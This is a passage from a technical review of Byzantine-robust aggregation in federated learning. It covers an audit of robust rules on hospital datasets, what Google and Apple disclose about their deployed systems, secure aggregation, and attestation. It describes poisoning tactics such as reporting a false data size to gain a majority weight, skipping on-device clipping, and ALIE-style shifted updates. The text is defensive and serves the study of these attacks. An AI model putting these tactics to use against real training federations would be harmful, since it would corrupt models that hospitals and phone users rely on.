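| Geometric median | 8.3 | 57.9% | 23.0 | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 8.3 | 19.5% | 23.0 | 75.2% |
| Krum | 8.7 | 10.2% | 23.8 | 70.1% |

Mixing raised the worst accuracy of every rule by 17 to 60 points, although according to the coefficients it should have made every rule worse by a factor of about three. Without mixing, the geometric median's worst accuracy was far higher than that of the trimmed mean, whose coefficient is less than half as large, and three times that of the coordinate-wise median, whose coefficient is the same.

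After mixing, the order of the four rules by accuracy does match the order of their coefficients. This is weak evidence, since the accuracies differ by at most nine points and their standard deviations over the five runs range from three to nine.

The geometric and coordinate-wise medians have the same coefficient because the proofs give them the same upper bound, but they behave differently on the data in this test. When each client's update changes a different parameter, the geometric median can equal the average while the coordinate-wise median is zero. Clients that mostly hold different digits tend to produce such updates. A worst-case coefficient depends only on the most damaging input, not on how often similar inputs occur.

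Centered clipping with a fixed radius does not fit into such a ranking. It has no finite κ because attackers can shift its output even when the honest clients agree completely, and *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) shows that extra clipping passes do not prevent this. By κ, clipping is worse than Krum, but it beat Krum in nearly all of Karimireddy and colleagues' tests and kept its accuracy when they varied the radius from 0.1 to 1,000. An attack on its reference point later defeated clipping, but that attack also hurt rules with finite coefficients, so the result does not support κ as a predictor of resilience.

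### From a small gradient to an accurate model

Even if a bound is tight and the squared gradient ends up small, the loss can remain high. In the two-layer example, both entries of the gradient are zero at a = b = 0, where the model predicts 0 for every input and the loss is 0.5. At a = b = 0.1, the squared gradient is only 0.02, but the loss is still 0.49. If an attacker kept the model this close to the saddle point at a = b = 0, a guarantee with an error floor of 0.02 would still hold.

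Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that their proof allows such an outcome and point to work by Allen-Zhu and colleagues that proves convergence to a local minimum. That result assumes that every noise value stays within a fixed bound, which rules out even normally distributed noise. Its algorithm also excludes suspected clients from training, either permanently or until it resets its list.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition holds in the regression test, so the excess loss is at most the squared gradient norm divided by 2μ. If μ is 0.2, a squared gradient norm of 0.02 guarantees an excess loss of at most 0.05. If μ is 0.001, the bound rises to 10, which is useless for most tasks. For a deep network, nobody knows a value of μ that holds for all parameters, or whether one exists.

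Going from loss to accuracy requires a further assumption. For classifiers trained with a squared loss, Toso and colleagues proved that the share of examples on which the model disagrees with the best possible classifier is at most

2E/γ²

Here E is the average squared error in the predicted class probabilities, and the margin γ is the smallest lead of the most likely class over the runner-up on any input. With E = 0.01, the model can disagree on at most 8% of examples if γ = 0.5 and at most 50% if γ = 0.2. A single handwritten digit that is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9 reduces γ to zero, and the theorem then gives no limit on the number of errors.

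## Hospital data and the record of deployed systems

Researchers often test robust rules by splitting MNIST or CIFAR-10 artificially among 20 to 100 clients. Hospital federations are smaller, and their data is divided less evenly. FLamby, a collection of seven medical datasets that keeps the original division between institutions, has two to six institutions per dataset. In one dataset, the largest institution has 28 times as much training data as the smallest.

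In November 2026, Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, audited eight aggregation rules on three of these datasets.

| Dataset | Institutions | Largest share of the data | Smallest share | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4 hospitals | Cleveland, 40.9% | Switzerland, 6.2% (30 patients) | Accuracy |
| Breast cancer survival | 6 regions | Northeast, 28.6% | Canada, 4.6% (40 patients) | C-index |
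| Skin lesions | 6 centres | Centre 0, 53.4% | Centre 5, 1.9% (351 images) | Balanced accuracy |

The C-index is the share of patient pairs that the model ranks correctly by survival. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on each diagnosis.

Malkani tested plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum, MultiKrum, Bulyan and centered clipping, with and without weighting by data size. Each institution acted as the attacker in turn, and then each pair did. The attackers trained on false labels, reversed their updates, sent random noise, or used inner-product manipulation or ALIE. The tests took 54,214 training runs.

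When a large hospital attacks, the model receives bad updates and also loses that hospital's good data. To separate the two effects, Malkani paired each attacked run with a run that left out the attacking hospital. Malkani still drew the missing hospital's random numbers, so the other hospitals trained on the same batches in both runs.

### Rules that small federations cannot use

Krum and MultiKrum need at least 2f + 3 clients and Bulyan needs 4f + 3, which rules them out for many hospital federations.

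| Rule | 4 hospitals, f = 1 | 6 hospitals, f = 1 | 6 hospitals, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulyan | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Krum, MultiKrum | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
| Trimmed mean | Same as median | Valid | Same as median |
| Median, geometric median, centered clipping | Valid | Valid | Valid |

With four hospitals and f = 2, no rule is valid because half of the clients may be Byzantine. Bucketing is also impossible with four hospitals because one attacker would corrupt one of only two buckets.

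A valid number of clients is not enough for a guarantee. Because the breakdown point is 1/(2 + B²), a federation can have a guarantee against one attacker among four hospitals only if B² is below 2, and among six only if B² is below 4.

### Weighting by data size

Federated averaging gives more weight to clients with more data. Malkani found that, when all clients were honest, this weighting raised the result of plain averaging from 70.9% to 74.3% on the heart data and from 49.6% to 54.8% on skin lesions.

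Weighting clients inside a robust rule, though, can let a client with more than half of the weight control the result. The weighted median is the value at which the cumulative weight, counted up from the smallest value, passes half of the total. Suppose clients are weighted by their number of skin images, and centre 0, with 53.4% of them, sends 10 for a parameter while the other five centres send 0. The weighted median is 10, whereas the ordinary median is 0. If centre 0 sends −1,000, the weighted median is −1,000. The same holds for the weighted geometric median, because a client with more than half of the weight outweighs all the others combined.

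In the attack-free runs, the other five centres therefore had almost no influence under either weighted rule. Centre 1's accuracy on its own patients was 43.1% under the weighted median, compared with 74.3% under weighted averaging. These five centres would have lost at most 0.7 points of accuracy by leaving the federation. When centre 0 attacked, the weighted median's accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing.

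The proofs require that fewer than half of the clients be Byzantine. When clients are weighted by the amount of data they report, Byzantine clients must instead hold less than half of the data. A single hospital can violate this condition by having at least half of the data or by overstating how much it has. Centre 5 has 351 images but would gain a majority of the weight by reporting 18,247. Malkani assumed that clients report their dataset sizes truthfully.

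Malkani recommends selecting or trimming updates by client count first, then applying the weights. When centre 0 attacked, the attack itself lowered performance by 3.0 points under a trimmed mean of this kind, compared with 25.1 under the weighted median.

### Missing data and attack damage

Each cell in the table gives the two parts of the accuracy loss when the largest institution attacks. The first number is the points lost in the twin run, where that institution was absent, and the second is the further loss from its attack. A minus sign means accuracy was slightly higher under attack than in the twin run.

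| Rule | Skin lesions | Heart disease | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.6 + 8.5 | 8.2 + 7.2 | 3.8 + 18.8 |
| Median | 7.5 + 3.8 | 19.1 − 0.3 | 4.4 + 3.6 |
| Centered clipping | 10.4 + 2.9 | 19.0 + 1.2 | 3.7 + 8.7 |
| Weighted average | 15.9 + 17.6 | 1.9 + 15.7 | 3.5 + 25.8 |
| Weighted median | 11.4 + 25.1 | 4.5 + 4.3 | 4.7 + 7.9 |
| Weighted centered clipping | 15.6 + 16.1 | 3.1 + 11.1 | 3.5 + 14.1 |

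(Malkani left ALIE out of this comparison. That attacker's update is built around an average that includes its own honest update, so it returns some of the missing data.)

Under the unweighted median, an attack by centre 0 lowered performance by 11.3 points, but two thirds of that drop would have occurred if the centre had simply left. On the heart data, nearly all of the loss came from Cleveland's absence. Anyone running a stress test without twin runs, in which the centre is absent instead of attacking, would have attributed the loss from absence to the defence.

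Malkani calls the loss of honest data unavoidable, but its size depends heavily on the rule. Without Cleveland, the median lost 19.1 points, plain averaging 8.2 and weighted averaging 1.9. The median probably does badly because it takes the middle of three values, so Switzerland's 30 patients count as much as Hungary's 172. When Cleveland attacked, the total loss, including the loss of its honest data, was 18.8 points for the median and 15.4 for plain averaging. Averaged over all attacks and attackers on the heart data, the valid unweighted robust rules ended between 64.1% and 65.0%, and plain averaging at 64.3%. But on the other two datasets, these robust rules limited the average loss from one attacker to between 1.5 and 5.5 points, compared with about 9 for plain averaging.

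### Which hospitals lose influence

In the audit, four unweighted robust rules (the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centered clipping) discounted whichever institution sent the most distant updates, regardless of its size. On the heart data this was Switzerland, the smallest, which had between 49% and 66% of an equal share of the influence. On the skin lesion data it was centre 0, the largest, which had 48% of an equal share under the median and 43% under the geometric median.

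Local accuracy at the smallest skin centre rose from 76.6% under plain averaging to 91.3% under the geometric median, but overall balanced accuracy fell from 49.6% to 44.2%. Krum did even worse on the breast cancer data. It selected the update from Canada, which had 40 patients, in roughly three quarters of the rounds, and the C-index fell from 82.0 to 69.0.

Averages over hospitals can hide harm to one of them. With four or six clients and one attacker, ALIE's original formula gives a shift of zero, so Malkani also ran a version with a fixed shift of one standard deviation. On the heart data, this version was the mildest attack on average, but the accuracy of the worst-served honest hospital fell by 9.5 points with median aggregation and by 0.3 points with plain averaging.

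Unweighted centered clipping performed best overall. Without attackers, it stayed within 0.2 points of plain averaging on two datasets and beat it by 2.5 points on the third. However, none of the attacks targeted its reference point, as Özfatura and colleagues did when they defeated it.

The audit is also limited to three datasets and to linear models, which for skin lesions are placed on top of a fixed image network. The breast cancer test data contain only 32 deaths. Malkani worked alone, but chose most settings by rules written in advance, reproduced FLamby's published baselines first, and released the code and all run records so others can check the results.

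### What operators disclose

Published accounts of production systems come mainly from large companies that train on phones. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes systems at Google, Apple and Meta. Google's phone keyboard is the best documented. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports training more than twenty of the keyboard's language models on populations estimated at 0.8 to 16.6 million devices. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that has since replaced its predecessor for some keyboard models. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes how Apple trained a model that chooses which app should answer a voice assistant request.

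| | Google, 2023 | Google, 2026 | Apple, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients per round | At least 6,500 | 6,500 | 5,000 (simulation) |
| Rounds | 430 to 3,600 | 3,000 and 5,000 for two models | 500 (simulation) |
| Maximum length of an update | 5 | Not stated | 0.1 (simulation) |
| Privacy noise, relative to that length | 7 | 5.16 (English model) | Not stated |
| Robust aggregation rule | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

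Apple's figures come from simulations that preceded the live training. The paper does not give the live cohort size, and it prints the words "ABSOLUTE NUMBER" in place of the number of available devices. After the live training, Apple tested the trained model on about 15 million devices.

Cohorts of 6,500 are far larger than the proofs for client sampling require, so a Byzantine majority is very unlikely to arise by chance. But those proofs assume that every client is equally likely to take part. In one 38-day run on Google's old system, 35.5 million devices were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Devices that were available more often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to be selected. An attacker with emulated phones that are always charging would have had the same advantage.

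The length limit and the noise are there for privacy, but the limit also works as norm-bounding. If 65 of 6,500 clients are malicious and obey a limit of 5, together they can shift the average by at most 0.05. However, Xu and colleagues apply the limit in the software on each phone, where a modified app could skip it, and they state that their privacy guarantee covers "well-behaved clients".

Google also limits how often a device takes part. In the old system, devices had to wait up to 144 hours between contributions, and no device contributed more than eight times in one English model's first 5,000 rounds. The new system reduced that maximum to three. These limits restrict each compromised phone, but they also rule out ordinary client momentum.

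In the new system, phones upload encrypted training data once, and the server computes the gradients inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that outsiders can check but not look into. A malicious phone can still upload false data, but it can no longer send an arbitrary gradient. The weaker attacker models of Peng and colleagues and of Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore fit this system better than the usual Byzantine model does. Daly and colleagues built the system for privacy and speed, and they do not discuss this effect or describe any test for poisoned uploads.

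### Secure aggregation

To protect clients' data, some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Suppose three clients hold the updates 2, 3 and 4. Clients 1 and 2 agree on a random number, 50, which client 1 adds and client 2 subtracts. Clients 1 and 3 do the same with −20, and clients 2 and 3 with 7. The server receives 32, −40 and 17, which look random but sum to 9, the same as 2 + 3 + 4. Real protocols also handle clients that drop out partway through.

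The server can still compute a plain average. It cannot compute anything that compares individual updates, which excludes almost every rule with a convergence proof:

- Krum, MultiKrum, Bulyan, spectral filters and nearest-neighbour mixing need the distances or differences between updates.
- The median and the trimmed mean have to sort the values.
- FLTrust and Zeno score each update separately.

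Client momentum still works under secure aggregation because each client computes it alone. Clipping, including centered clipping, also works if clients do it themselves around a reference point that everyone knows, but the server then relies on the attacker to clip its own update. Secure aggregation caps the damage because its sums wrap around at a fixed value, but the cap is loose. By the formulas of Xu and colleagues, one client could give the average update a length of about 150 in a model with 2.4 million parameters and a length limit of 5.

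A server can compromise between privacy and robustness by running secure aggregation within groups and applying a robust rule to the group averages, as Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo proposed. With 65 attackers among 6,500 clients, a median-type rule needs more than 130 groups, so each average hides a client's update among fewer than 50 updates instead of 6,500.

Cryptographers have also built protocols that run robust rules on hidden updates. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing protocols mostly enforce simple checks, such as a limit on an update's length, which a client can prove it has met without revealing the update. Its own system can run Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust. The system needs several servers, at least one of them honest, which work on encrypted updates multiplied by a secret random number. If that number is 7, the values 2, 3 and 4 become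 14, 21 and 28, which the servers can sort without knowing the originals.

*Giskard* finds the median of each parameter by counting how many clients have a value at or below a threshold, then raising or lowering the threshold until about half of them do. Each client must prove that its hidden response is 0 or 1, so a Byzantine client can change a count by at most one.

*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) uses nearest-neighbour mixing followed by Krum or MultiKrum. The server learns the distances between updates but not the updates, and the proven coefficient is the same as for mixing without privacy. The load on each client grows with the number of parameters times the square of the number of clients. With 100 clients and 200,000 parameters, that is about two billion numbers per client per round, ignoring constants, which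 is not feasible for phones.

Little of this has reached standard software. Chen and colleagues listed nine industrial platforms. Two offer a robust rule such as Krum, four offer secure aggregation, and only IBM's offers both. The list covers what the software can do, but operators may leave those features off. For hospitals, *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes secure aggregation as often the most practical baseline. A federation that follows this advice cannot run most of the rules in Malkani's audit without further cryptography.

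### Checks on clients

A server could also check how a client produced its update. In remote attestation, protected hardware on the client's device signs a record of the program that ran. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype on Raspberry Pi computers that records the order of the program's steps and how the program uses the data, gradients and model during training. The server rejects updates whose records look wrong.

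This catches an attacker who rewrites gradients. It does not catch labels that were false from the start, because a correct program trained on them leaves a normal record. The prototype also does not directly defend against physical tampering with the device. Intel's OpenFL, a system for institutions, can likewise run training in sealed hardware on the client. The accounts from Google and Apple describe no such check on phones.

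### The public record of attacks

No public source documents an attack by clients on a deployed federated model. General surveys of data poisoning describe other kinds of system. For example, the prominent cases listed by INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, include Microsoft's Tay chatbot, the poisoning of web-scale datasets through Wikipedia and LAION, and the Pravda network. In *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues promise examples from healthcare, finance and vehicles, but they draw them from a mix of documented incidents, academic research and industry reports.

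The closest thing to a documented failure in production was accidental. Xu and colleagues report that one German keyboard model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds because of how the system adjusted its length limit.

The lack of published attacks is weak evidence of safety, because companies have little reason to publish them and known attacks can stay private. MITRE (2024), a US non-profit, runs a scheme in which trusted contributors share AI incidents in anonymised form. When Trend Micro, a security company, submitted a case study to MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI, MITRE had accepted only 31 since 2020.

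Operators may also fail to notice an attack. A backdoor barely affects ordinary accuracy, and under secure aggregation nobody can inspect the individual updates afterwards. Suppose an operator has launched 30 models, about as many as Google had by 2024, and noticed no attacks. If it would notice every attack, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of models are attacked. If it would notice only one attack in ten, that upper limit rises to 95% of models. An authorized test attack on a live system would be much better evidence, but none of these operators reports having tried one.

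### What an operator can check before a run

An operator can check some conditions of the guarantees with arithmetic, although each check leaves something open.

| Quantity | Check before the run | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients n and tolerated number f | The rule is valid for this n and f | The true number of Byzantine clients |
| Data shares | The f largest clients hold less than half of the data, if weights enter the robust rule | Whether clients report their data truthfully |
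| Cohort size | The cohort is large enough for the assumed Byzantine share | Whether attackers are available more often than honest clients |
| Visibility of updates | The privacy protocol lets the server compute the rule | Whether clients clip their own updates as instructed |

The operator has to recheck the data shares whenever a client drops out. In the heart federation, no hospital holds a majority of the data, but if Cleveland leaves, Hungary holds 59.9% of what remains.

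Before training, an operator cannot establish the heterogeneity constants G and B, the noise bound σ² or the smoothness constant L for all parameter values. A pilot run can estimate them only for the models it passes through, and a Byzantine client can behave normally until the pilot ends. The operator also cannot confirm that the same clients will be Byzantine throughout training, or that the data behind an honestly computed update are accurate.
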